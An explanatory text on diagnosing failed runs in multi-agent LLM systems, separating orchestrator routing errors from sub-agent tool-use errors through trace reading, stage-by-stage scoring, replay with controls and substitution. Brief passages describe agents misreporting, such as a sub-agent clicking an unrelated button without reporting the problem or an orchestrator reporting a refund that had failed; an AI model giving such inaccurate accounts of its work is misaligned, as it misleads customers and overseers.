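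Some failures fit none of the six classes, so the tester needs an "unexplained" category. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) audited 300 customer-service runs, of which 45 failed. In 41 of these the records ended up wrong, and in the other 4 the agent failed to communicate something. Yet the audit found no wrong choice of action and no wrong arguments in any run. Perhaps the agents left out a necessary step or misapplied a policy. Having to label each failure "routing" or "tool use" would have hidden that the audit couldn't explain them.

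### Cases that are hard to place

In their analysis of failed builds, Srivastava and colleagues distinguish between requirements the builder never got from the customer and those it got but then lost or carried out wrongly. They blame a missing question only if there is evidence that not asking led to the wrong behaviour. The printer company can make the same distinction for its orchestrator. If a customer never gave an order number, the orchestrator should have asked for it. If the customer gave the number and the orchestrator left it out, the fault is in the hand-over message.

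A message can also be complete but wrong. *Lost in Delegation* compared models that searched the web themselves with models that had to delegate each search to a sub-agent running the same model. One question asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its sub-agent about the song of that name by Lord Huron. The sub-agent correctly replied 2015. It had chosen the right tool, searched for the right thing and reported the result accurately, so it would have scored full marks on a test of its tool use.

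When GPT-5 delegated questions about books newer than its training data, it often introduced errors into its message to the sub-agent. If it added a medium such as "book" or "film", the medium was right only 4% to 6% of the time. It answered 91% of questions about these books correctly when it searched directly, but only 60% when it had to delegate. Testers should compare the message with the customer's request and look for additions as well as omissions.

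Wrong arguments don't always produce an error message. Srivastava and colleagues describe a banking agent that needed to transfer a customer to a human and give a reason code. The agent supplied only a written summary, but the transfer tool ran successfully and recorded the reason as "other". A search of the trace for errors would find nothing, so the tester has to compare the arguments with what the task required. A trace can also contain what looks like a correct call when no tool ran. In Yu and colleagues' traces, MiniMax-M2.7 sometimes wrote out a tool call as ordinary text. The printer company would class this as a wrong tool, since the sub-agent called none.

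When a tool returns an error, the tester has to decide whether the agent could have done anything about it. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes internal errors, such as wrong arguments, from external errors, which are beyond the agent's control. Its benchmark has 4,450 functions and 830 questions, each of which an agent can answer in at least two ways. When the researchers made functions fail so that the agent needed a backup plan, accuracy fell from 71% to 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 61% to 38% for GPT-4o. Newer models may recover more often, but the distinction is still useful. If the printer company's refund tool is down and there is no other way to pay the customer, the sub-agent can only report the problem, and its own mistake would be to report a successful refund.

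Delegation may make it harder to recover from tool errors, because sub-agents don't always report them. In *Lost in Delegation*, when a website blocked access to a page, models that searched for themselves answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for models that had to delegate. Delegation also lowered accuracy on some questions without such errors, so the 19-point gap probably overstates the effect on recovery.

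Either the sub-agent or the orchestrator can ignore a correct result. In one run, a sub-agent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator overruled it because it remembered the year as 2022. Orchestrators challenged fewer than 1% of correct answers, but they sent the same question out again after 6% to 9% of them. Repeating a question wastes time but doesn't necessarily harm the result.

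*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that agents ignored a relevant result or didn't share it in 300 traces, and misread one in only 14. When a wrong answer follows a correct tool result, it therefore makes sense to check first whether the result reached the agent that needed it.

### What caused the 43 failures

The printer company's team reads all 43 traces. It confirms that in the 27 runs with a suitable sub-agent, that sub-agent did have the tool it needed. The failures divide like this:

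| Class | Failed runs | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sub-agent | 16 | Orchestrator |
| Poor hand-over message | 10 | Orchestrator |
| Wrong tool | 3 | Sub-agent |
| Wrong arguments | 7 | Sub-agent |
| Tool error | 4 | Tool |
| Correct result ignored | 3 | Sub-agent |
| All | 43 | |

Routing accounts for 16 of the 43 failures (37%) if it means only the choice of sub-agent, and 26 (60%) if it also includes the hand-over message. The company could therefore draw opposite conclusions about what to fix from the same traces. Under the narrower definition, most of the failures seem to lie with the sub-agents, so their developers would get the work, while under the broader one the company would fix the orchestrator first.

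The narrow definition would waste some of the developers' time. They would receive 27 failures, but in 10 of them the sub-agent never had the information it needed. They might rewrite its instructions, rerun the isolated tests and find that it still passes. Only 13 of the 27 are tool-use failures that a sub-agent could have avoided. This also helps explain the gap between the isolated tests and the full runs. Based on the isolated tests, we would expect 9 failures among the 180 correctly routed requests, which is not far from 13. Most of the other 14 came from incomplete messages and tools that stopped working, which the isolated tests didn't reproduce.

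The wide definition also has a weakness, because it combines two faults that need different repairs. Clearer descriptions of the sub-agents might prevent some of the 16 wrong choices but would not improve the 10 poor messages. To fix those, the team could tell the orchestrator what to include or have the program attach the customer's own words to every message. The team might also decide that a sub-agent should ask when a message is unclear, which would make both agents partly responsible. It is best to report the classes separately and agree on the rules before anyone reads the traces. Otherwise, developers will be tempted to choose the definition that favours their own part of the system.

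With 43 failures, each of the two shares has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The shares also don't measure how many failures a fix would prevent, since some of the 16 misrouted requests might have failed even with the right sub-agent. To measure the gain from fixing each part, the team would have to replace that part and run the requests again.

### Why the line blurs when sub-agents are tools

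Many orchestrators delegate through an ordinary tool call, so a routing decision can look much like a call that issues a refund in a trace. Yu and colleagues classify a step as delegation solely by the kind of tool it uses.

*EvoDS* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) treats sub-agents in the same way. Its data analysis system has a manager with five sub-agents for jobs such as cleaning data and drawing charts. The manager's list of possible actions includes both the sub-agents and its tools for running code.

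If a sub-agent is a tool, every routing failure is also a tool-use failure by the orchestrator. The same errors can occur at both levels:

| Error | By the orchestrator | By a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Calls the orders sub-agent about a double charge | Cancels an order instead of changing its address |
| Wrong arguments | Leaves the order number out of the message | Enters the wrong amount for a refund |
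| Tool error | Gets no reply because the sub-agent ran out of steps | Gets no reply because the payment system timed out |
| Result misused | Reports a refund that billing said had failed | Reports a delivered parcel as lost |

Published lists of tool-use errors often don't distinguish the two levels. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes a scheme with four categories of error: invoking a tool, specifying its input, executing it and interpreting its output. These categories match the table's four rows but not its columns. A team that used the scheme for the printer company would put the 16 wrong choices of sub-agent and the 3 wrong choices of tool in the same category. Separating delegation calls from other calls by tool name avoids this.

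Tool names are less helpful for telling these failures apart when one decision selects both the agent and the tool. The router in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* chooses directly among 584 tools that belong to 110 agents. If it picks Outlook's tool for sending email when the user needs Gmail's, it has chosen both the wrong agent and the wrong tool. When sub-agents can delegate work too, as in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the tester has to classify each hand-over separately, because a sub-agent acts as an orchestrator for the part it delegates.

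Reorganising a system can also turn routing failures into tool-use failures. In the printer company's test, the orchestrator sent 2 billing requests to the orders sub-agent and 3 orders requests to billing. If the company merged those two sub-agents, these 5 requests would no longer count as misroutes, and routing accuracy would rise from 90% to 92.5%. But the merged sub-agent might pick the wrong tool for the same 5 requests, and then those customers would be no better off. Before comparing routing scores across two designs, the team should check that the wrong-tool count hasn't risen by as much as the misroutes have fallen.

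### Scoring one stage at a time

Scoring the stages in order and dropping a request as soon as it fails one is quicker than reading every trace. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes this method for a large company's question-answering system. Subject-matter experts labelled each query with the right agents, the documents and passages they should find, and a reference answer. The engineers scored the search and the answer only for correctly routed queries, and also checked whether the documents supported each answer.

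The engineers did this to avoid blaming one stage for another's errors. If a question about holiday pay goes to an agent that holds only technical manuals, that agent can't find the right document, so it would be unfair to count this as a search failure. They also listed every routing error in a report, separating partly correct choices from complete misses. By working on the errors that mattered most, they raised routing accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s.

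The method is a good first step, but its stages don't cover every kind of failure. If an orchestrator rewrites the question before passing it on, a bad rewrite will look like a search failure. The method would likewise count the printer company's 10 poor hand-over messages as sub-agent failures, so the message needs its own check between routing and tool use. A team must also decide what to do with partly correct routing. If a query needs two agents and reaches only one, dropping it removes a search that may have worked well, while keeping it means scoring the search on documents that no agent was asked to find.

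There is also a bias in the later scores. Vague requests are harder to route and harder to fulfil. If the orchestrator misroutes them more often, the requests that remain are easier than average, and they flatter the sub-agents. Suppose 50 of the printer company's 200 requests are vague, and all 20 misroutes are among them:

| | Requests | Correctly routed | Successes among those |
|---|---|---|---|
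| Clear | 150 | 150 | 138 (92%) |
| Vague | 50 | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| All | 200 | 180 | 153 (85%) |

The sub-agents appear to succeed 85% of the time. If they had received all 50 vague requests and still handled half of them, they would have succeeded on 138 + 25 = 163 of the 200, or 81.5%. Even this figure may be too high, because the vague requests that the orchestrator misrouted are probably the vaguest.

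The bias can make an improvement look like a setback. If the team repairs the orchestrator so that it routes everything correctly, the sub-agents' measured success rate falls from 85% to 81.5%, even though they haven't changed. Their developers might then look for a fault that doesn't exist. A fairer comparison uses only the requests that both versions of the orchestrator routed correctly. To judge the sub-agents on everything they should handle, the team has to send them the misrouted requests too.

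### Finding the right tool and using it

The balance between choosing badly and using a tool badly depends partly on how much there is to choose from. In *Hell or High Water*, agents had to search for suitable functions among the 4,450. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds:

- The right function never appeared in the agent's search results.
- It appeared, but the agent never tried it.
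- The agent found only part of a sequence of functions, or used them in the wrong order.
- The agent tried the right function but couldn't use it correctly.

For all five models, 77% to 87% of failures were of the first two kinds, and only 6% to 14% came from using the right function badly. The models ran as single agents without an orchestrator, but finding the right function is similar to choosing the right sub-agent.

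The researchers also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a fixed list of functions, so that it didn't need to search. With 3 functions, bad use of the right one caused 51% of the failures. With 81, it caused only 30%, but total failures rose from 211 to 510, so failures from bad use increased from about 108 to 151. Failures to recognise the right function grew much faster, from about 69 to 280. A team that reports only percentages could conclude that its agents had become better at using tools when they had become worse. The printer company should therefore report the number of failures in each class along with the number of requests.

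*Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* splits the choice of tool into finding suitable tools and telling them apart from unsuitable ones. It uses 4,105 requests written with the help of an LLM. As the catalogue grew from 10 agents to 110, GPT-5.4's F1 score on requests that didn't name a tool fell from 58% to 42%. When the router was given a shortlist of 20 tools that always included every suitable one, its score still fell from 79% to 69% as the catalogue grew.

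Some of that 10-point drop is because F1 penalises a router for picking only one of several acceptable tools, and the average number of acceptable tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2. But precision on the full catalogue also fell, from 68% to 60%, so the router was making more bad choices too.

In practice nobody can supply a perfect shortlist. When a text-embedding model built the shortlist by comparing the meaning of the request with each tool's description, the router scored 52.5% on the full catalogue. That is 16 points below the 69% it scored with a perfect shortlist, and the gap measures how much a better search could improve the score. Without a shortlist, the router failed to pick any suitable tool for 31% of requests. With the embedding model's shortlist, that figure fell to 10%, but for another 9% the shortlist contained no suitable tool. A tester who saw only the router's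 final choice would blame the router for the search's failures as well as its own.

Very few errors involved the right agent but the wrong tool (less than 3% of the router's choices). The router far more often chose a general-purpose agent or an unrelated group of tools. The study didn't run the tools, so it can't show how often the router would have given them the wrong arguments.

### Choosing the sub-agent first

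An orchestrator chooses a sub-agent, which then chooses a tool. Wu and Lim tested whether splitting the choice into two steps like this helps. In their system, REFLEX, a small model called Jev picks from a fixed list of options and outputs a confidence level, and a larger LLM takes over when that confidence is low. In one experiment, Jev first chose a family of tools and then a tool within it. At first, this did worse than choosing from the whole list at once.

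The researchers then found that their software had given Jev only the names of the families, without the descriptions they had written. The comparison had other faults, including a prompt for another model that left out any tool without a description, so that model was scored on options it had never seen. After the researchers fixed these faults, the two-step version gained 5 to 10 percentage points. Once Jev had the right family, it always picked the right tool. The remaining errors came from families whose boundaries weren't clear.

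When a team finds many misroutes, the orchestrator's model may still be choosing sensibly from the information it has. Before replacing the model or rewriting its instructions, the team should check the trace for the exact descriptions the model received. The repair doesn't prove that two steps are better than one, because choosing from the whole list was already close to perfect on these tests and left little room for improvement.

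Wu and Lim found that Jev was much worse at deciding whether to act at all. On tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, Jev chose the right function in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions. When it had to decide whether any function was appropriate, it was right in only 52 of 100 cases. For the printer company, the equivalent mistake would be to issue a refund when the customer had only asked whether one was possible.

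Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for two steps. They assume that an agent gives each option a score, equal to its true usefulness plus a random error, and picks the highest. For a single agent with K tools, the chance of picking the wrong one is at most

(K − 1) × exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

Here Δ is the gap in usefulness between the best tool and the next best, and σ is the typical size of the random error. With N sub-agents, of which the right one has k tools, the chance is at most

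(N − 1) × exp(−Δ_M² / 4σ_M²) + (k − 1) × exp(−Δ_S² / 4σ_S²)

The first term covers the orchestrator choosing the wrong sub-agent, and the second covers the right sub-agent choosing the wrong tool. The printer company's sub-agents have seven tools in total, two of them in billing. Suppose each exponential equals 0.02. A single agent with all seven tools has six wrong options, so its limit is 6 × 0.02 = 12%. For a billing request, the orchestrator has two wrong options and the billing sub-agent has one, so their combined limit is (2 + 1) × 0.02 = 6%.

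The result assumes that no tool belongs to two sub-agents and that the random errors are independent and normally distributed. It also assumes that the manager judges sub-agents about as accurately as a single agent judges tools, which is doubtful if the sub-agents' descriptions are poor. Finally, it assumes that the sub-agent's errors are no larger than the single agent's, on the grounds that the sub-agent works with a narrower and more relevant context.

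A poor hand-over message breaks that last assumption. If missing information doubles the variance of the billing sub-agent's errors (σ_S²), the sub-agent's exponential term rises from 0.02 to about 0.14. The limit for the two steps becomes 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18, or 18%, which is worse than the single agent's 12%. Even when all the assumptions hold, a lower limit doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because each true error rate could be anywhere below its limit. The formula also covers only which tool the agent chooses, not the arguments it passes or how it uses the result.

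Yang and colleagues support the argument with an experiment in which replacing the manager and sub-agents with a single level lowered the average score on four data-analysis benchmarks from 0.424 to 0.389. But the researchers scored whole tasks and didn't count wrong choices of tool. The sub-agents also kept the manager's context short, which could explain part of the difference. Two of the benchmarks are also small. One has 10 tasks, and the other has 102, where the difference is about 12 successes against 7.

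*Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* includes a more direct comparison. On the full catalogue, an LLM that chose agents first and tools second scored 48%, compared with 42% for choosing from all the tools at once and 52.5% with a shortlist. Its first step selected a suitable agent 83% of the time, and the second step had no way to correct the rest. In the printer company's system, by contrast, a sub-agent can return a request it can't handle, as happened in the 4 recovered misroutes.

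## Finding the step that caused a failed run

The printer company's team classified its 43 failed runs by reading each trace from the start and stopping at the first mistake that the run never recovered from. This works well for short traces, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that in longer ones, the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

Blaming a failure on one step also means guessing that the run would have succeeded if that step had been different. A tester can check the guess by changing the step and letting the system continue from there.

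### Decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If τ is the original run and τ′ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, that mistake is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible.

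In the cracked-screen example, the orchestrator sent the customer's refund request to the technical sub-agent. It could have avoided the failure by choosing billing at the start, or by noticing that the sub-agent's reply didn't address the refund and calling billing then. Both mistakes are decisive, so the cause is the earlier one, the misroute.

Choosing the earliest error could lead testers to blame the orchestrator too often, because it acts first. Suppose the orders sub-agent cancels an order when it should have changed the delivery address. The orchestrator's hand-over message was complete, but a tester might argue that it should have included "don't cancel the order". The run would probably have succeeded with that addition, and the message came before the cancellation, so the tester would blame the orchestrator. To avoid this, testers have to decide whether a step was a mistake before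 they ask whether changing it would have helped.

In their definition, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the actions after the corrected step are adjusted to be correct. Taken literally, this assumption makes an early mistake decisive even if a later, unrelated mistake would have made the run fail anyway.

The labels that Zhang and colleagues collected don't show an obvious bias of this kind. Some of their runs come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. The annotators most often blamed WebSurfer, the agent that operates a web browser, rather than the orchestrator. This doesn't rule out a bias, since nobody knows how often each agent was actually at fault.

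*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which defines the cause as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later, the fact-checking agent is at fault. In the cracked-screen example, if the technical sub-agent's instructions told it to return refund requests, the failure would be the sub-agent's fault under this rule but the orchestrator's under the rule of Zhang and colleagues. If the printer company switched to this rule, it might attribute some of its 16 "wrong sub-agent" failures to the sub-agents, even though the traces would be the same.

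Formally, the "inevitable" rule requires every possible continuation to fail, but an LLM agent could in principle recover from almost anything while the run is still going. Annotators therefore have to judge which recoveries were reasonable to expect.

### How well people and models find them

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, which require research and tool use. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and each of these systems contributed one run. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

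Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per run for all of them combined. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion. The work was difficult partly because several agents often made mistakes in the same run. The experts also had to visit websites to check whether an agent had missed information or the site had never contained it.

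The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could do the same job in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops when it sees a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

Reading the whole run at once named the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, but named the right step in only about 9%. Going through the run step by step named the right step most often, in 14.2% of cases, but named the right agent in only 32%. Random guessing would have found the right agent 21% of the time and the right step 12% of the time, so even the best method was hardly better than chance at finding the step.

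The results are more useful in aggregate. On the Magentic-One runs, all three methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent responsible for the most failures. A team could use such a method to decide which agent to examine first, without relying on its result for any single run.

Uncertain labels account for some of the errors. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 29 Magentic-One runs in Who&When that came from GAIA and judged the labels uncertain in 14 of them, some for more than one reason. In nine, the system had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. In five, either the orchestrator or a sub-agent could be blamed. In one run, the orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a button that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. GPT-5 matched 53% of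 the labels on the 15 clear runs and 7% on the 14 uncertain ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that uncertain labels can make a model look much worse than it is, although GPT-5 was still wrong on nearly half of the clear runs.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct cause. Three experts independently read 289 traces and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16% of the marked steps, and 56% were marked by just one expert. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so part of the disagreement may be about which mistakes were too minor to mark.

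Agreement was much higher for a set of 536 failures in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Three annotators practised on examples, then each chose the earliest step that was visibly faulty in the trace and that someone could act on. All three chose the same step in 74% of runs. Clear instructions probably helped, but in most of these runs the faulty step came very early, which left fewer steps to disagree about. The printer company's traces are short too, so its team could reasonably expect good agreement if it practised on a few traces first.

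### The best results from 2026

Reported scores have risen since Who&When, but the studies used different data:

| Test set | Failed runs | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | GPT-4o, step by step | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | An agent that searches the trace and replays steps | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | 218 | A small model trained on labelled failures | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 | The same kind of trained model | 90.9% |

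Chen and colleagues created TraceElephant from failed runs of three systems, including Magentic-One. Their best method, which used replay, identified the agent at fault in 66.7% of cases and the step at fault in 33.3%. Without replay, the figures were 65.9% and 30.3%, so replay helped find the step in only about six more runs.

Much of the improvement over Who&When seems to come from fuller traces. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their own traces, the all-at-once method's step accuracy fell from 28% to 16%. Testers should therefore log the complete input to every model call, because without it they can't tell whether the orchestrator left out an order number or never received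 it.

Models were also better at finding errors that occurred late in a run. In the Magentic-One runs, they found the right step 52% of the time if the error came in the last third of the run, but only 8% if it came in the first third. Routing decisions tend to come early, so these tools are weakest on the mistakes that matter most for testing an orchestrator. Orchestrators and planners caused between 18% and 29% of the failures in TraceElephant, depending on the system.

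The 90.9% comes from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method compares the wording of the steps in a trace, using patterns learned from labelled failures. In Who&When Pro, researchers had inserted the errors, so the correct answers were known. The runs were also short, averaging about 6 steps to choose from, compared with 27 in TraceElephant. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, the same approach found 27.1% of the decisive steps. The lower figure deserves more weight when a team is estimating how a tool would do on the team's own failures.

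Even the two TraceElephant results aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues gave their method the correct answer to each task, and without the answers its step accuracy fell to 27.6%. Duan and colleagues trained their model on labels from other runs in the same dataset. Another study, *ReCast* (2026), uses only 175 of the failures. In and colleagues measure how well a model ranks the steps that the experts marked, rather than its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on their Magentic-One traces, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.13. Combining it with two OpenAI models raised the score to about 0.50.

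### Replaying a run from one step

Replay doesn't need a label, because the outcome shows whether a correction works. To test the misroute in the cracked-screen run, the printer company's team would go through four steps:

1. **Restore the run.** The team returns the test records, the agents' conversations and the clock to their state just before the routing decision.
2. **Change one step.** It replaces the call to the technical sub-agent with a call to billing.
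3. **Continue.** The agents carry on live, with the same models, instructions and tools. The team can't reuse the later part of the trace, because those messages were responses to the original step.
4. **Compare.** The team judges each result by the usual success criteria and compares it with replays in which the original step was left unchanged.

A tester who changes a routing decision also has to change the hand-over message. The message to the technical sub-agent probably asked it to check a printer, which is no use to billing. If the tester writes a perfect message to billing, the replay measures the combined effect of better routing and a better message. To test the routing alone, the tester can set the recipient to billing and have the orchestrator write the message.

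There are several ways to restore a run. Ma and colleagues saved the system's state at every step so they could load it later. Luan and colleagues restarted the system and replayed the recorded model outputs and tool results up to the chosen step, instead of calling the models and tools again. They stopped the replay if any request differed from the recorded one.

It's easy to restore a run incompletely. Liu and Lu (2026) examined this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps for testing agents. They re-ran the recorded code from all 71 failures in an old set of runs, without calling a model. They replayed each failure twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 attempts. A replay counted as faithful if its printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original.

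With the benchmark's stated settings, 42 of the 71 failures passed this check. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed. Most of the additional 26 had differed only in text about when a login token expired. When the check covered only the database and the test results, 66 passed without the reset and 70 with it.

The looser check isn't always good enough, because an agent might react to text that the check ignores. Even the strict check missed differences in hidden state. In one case, two replays passed the strict check, but the same password-reset request then produced different database entries because the random-number generators were at different points. In another test, an old login still worked after a logout in one replay but not in the other. The printer company should therefore restore login sessions and random seeds as well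 as its customer records. Liu and Lu didn't test any repairs, so their study can't show how often such differences would change a conclusion about the cause of a failure.

### Why a replay needs a control

Suppose the team replays the cracked-screen run ten times with the request sent to billing, and six replays succeed. The team also replays the run ten times with the original call to the technical sub-agent, and four succeed, because the technical sub-agent sometimes returns the request and the orchestrator then tries billing. The correction therefore accounts for only two of the six successes.

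The control is necessary because the team chose this run because it had failed. Some runs fail by chance and will often succeed on another attempt, whatever the team changes. Without a control, even a useless correction would have appeared to repair this run 40% of the time.

Two extra successes are also weak evidence. If the correction made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about two-thirds of the time. By the earlier formula for planning comparisons, the team would need about 95 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 40% and 60%. Running that many is rarely worthwhile for one failure. Ten replays of each kind are enough to detect a large effect, such as nine successes with the correction and one with the original step.

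*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone making such a claim should rerun the agent with that thing removed or replaced, repeat the test, and include replays with the history unedited. Otherwise, they should use a method of estimating causes that has itself been checked against such replays.

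*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this kind of control. A single agent with 15 tools did office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. The benchmark uses 62 failures that the agent tended to repeat, with an average of 66 steps each. For each failed run, 13 leading models each had to choose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued from that point five times. The score was the agent's success rate in those five runs minus its success rate in five replays that kept the original action at the same step.

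The best model, Grok 4.7, succeeded in 55.8% of replays and scored 51.3 points after the subtraction. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. As a baseline, the researchers also restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, and 27.7% of these replays succeeded. This is surprisingly high, because they had excluded failures that often recovered when restarted from the agent's first irreversible action. The baseline result shows why the control replay has to start at the same step as the corrected one.

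One of the runs illustrates this well. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its only error was a missing or incomplete email. Different models suggested different corrections:

| Step changed | Correction | Successes with correction | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
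| 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The original refund was correct, so changing it did harm. If the researchers had counted only successes with the correction, the change would have looked useless rather than harmful. The agent did better when restarted at step 42 than at step 43, probably because it had another chance to write the email. Judging the better email against the control from step 42 would have made the correction look half as useful as it was.

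Replay also exposes a shortcut that can work on labelled data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) found that always naming the last step as the faulty one was right between 67% and 96% of the time on existing test sets. The last step is usually where the agent gave up. The shortcut would do badly on the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, where most decisive errors came early. When Canale and Soulis made one model always correct the last step, its score fell from 45 points to 28. Anyone who buys or builds a tool for finding faulty steps should compare it with simple rules like this one.

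### How often corrections repair a run

ReplayRCA made its corrections in a single-agent system. Ma and colleagues used a method called DoVer to test corrections to an orchestrator. An LLM divides a failed run into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and suggests a faulty step in each one. It then rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or its message to a sub-agent, and the system continues from there. The researchers ran each corrected version three times.

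On Magentic-One, 17.6% of the corrected runs succeeded for tasks from Who&When, and 27.5% for an easier set from GAIA. In a different system that solved maths problems, 49% succeeded. These are raw success rates, with nothing subtracted for runs that would have recovered anyway, so they are comparable to the "six in ten" in the example, not the "two in ten". Chance could account for a small or large share of these successes. Random restarts succeeded 27.7% of the time in ReplayRCA, but when Luan and colleagues reran failed Magentic-One tasks from the beginning, only 8.8% succeeded within three attempts. Both used other models and tasks, so only a control in the same system could show how large the share is.

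When DoVer replayed runs from the Who&When tasks to test suggested causes, about 16% of the causes were confirmed, meaning that at least two of the three replays succeeded. About 18% were refuted, some showed partial progress, and around 60% were inconclusive, often because a sub-agent couldn't carry out the corrected instruction. In one run, the orchestrator told WebSurfer to go straight to the bottom of a page, but WebSurfer had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive. When a replay with a better hand-over message fails, the cause may therefore be a missing tool rather than the message.

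Luan and colleagues wanted to know whether repairs fix the original fault or only give the system another try. They ran 200 web tasks on three multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One, and collected 536 failures. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Restoring the run up to the faulty step and continuing from there reproduced it 81% of the time. The difference was largest in runs with many steps before the fault, where a full rerun has more chances to diverge.

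They then compared several ways of repairing the 536 failures:

| Repair method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at a suspicious step, with advice about the problem | 1 | 108 (20.1%) |
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Run again after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Run again with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 20 (3.7%) |
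| Restart at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Restart at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |

Restarting at a suspicious step was about five times as effective as restarting at a random one, so chance explains little of the method's success. But the method also gave the agents advice, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of choosing a better step. General feedback on the failed answer was no better than trying again.

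Some of the repairs were lucky guesses. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents didn't find the data they needed on the web pages, but in one rerun the system guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the answer was accepted. The team at the printer company should check the records and the trace of a repaired run before concluding that the fault is gone.

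Successful runs were unstable too. When 54 successful runs were each repeated three times, 85 of the 162 repeats failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. The model's temperature was zero throughout, which is further evidence that this setting doesn't make agents predictable.

### A repair is not always the cause

A correction can work even if the step it changes wasn't where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A tester can repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the refund. Both corrections would score well in a replay, even though the problem began at step 5. In 5 of their 62 failures, no model found a correction that worked. Some of these runs may contain several independent mistakes, with no single decisive step.

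This matters when a team uses replay to divide the blame between an orchestrator and its sub-agents. DoVer changes only what the orchestrator writes, so every repair it finds is a change to the orchestrator, even if the weakness is in a sub-agent that needs unusually careful instructions. The printer company could make the same mistake with its 10 failures from poor hand-over messages. To avoid it, the team can replay each run in two ways, either adding the missing information to the message or leaving the message alone and making the sub-agent ask for the information. If both work, the company has to decide whether the orchestrator should be responsible for including the information or the sub-agent for asking for it.

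Replaying all 43 failures ten times with a correction and ten times without would take 860 runs, more than four times as many as the original test, so it makes sense to start with the failures whose cause the readers disagree about and those that would take a lot of work to fix. A new instruction that fixes several misroutes might also break some of the 157 runs that succeeded. Replaying only the failures can't show this, so the team has to test the change on all 200 requests before adopting it.

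## Replacing parts of the system to measure what routing costs

Replaying single runs shows the printer company which corrections work, but not how many more customers it would satisfy if its orchestrator always chose correctly. To measure this, the team can replace the orchestrator's choices with correct ones throughout the test and count the successes again.

### Four versions of the same test

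A substitution experiment runs the same requests through several versions of a system, each with a different part replaced by an ideal stand-in. An oracle router replaces the orchestrator's choice of sub-agent. It is a short program that looks up the team's label for each request and picks the sub-agent the label names. The orchestrator still writes the hand-over message, so only the choice changes.

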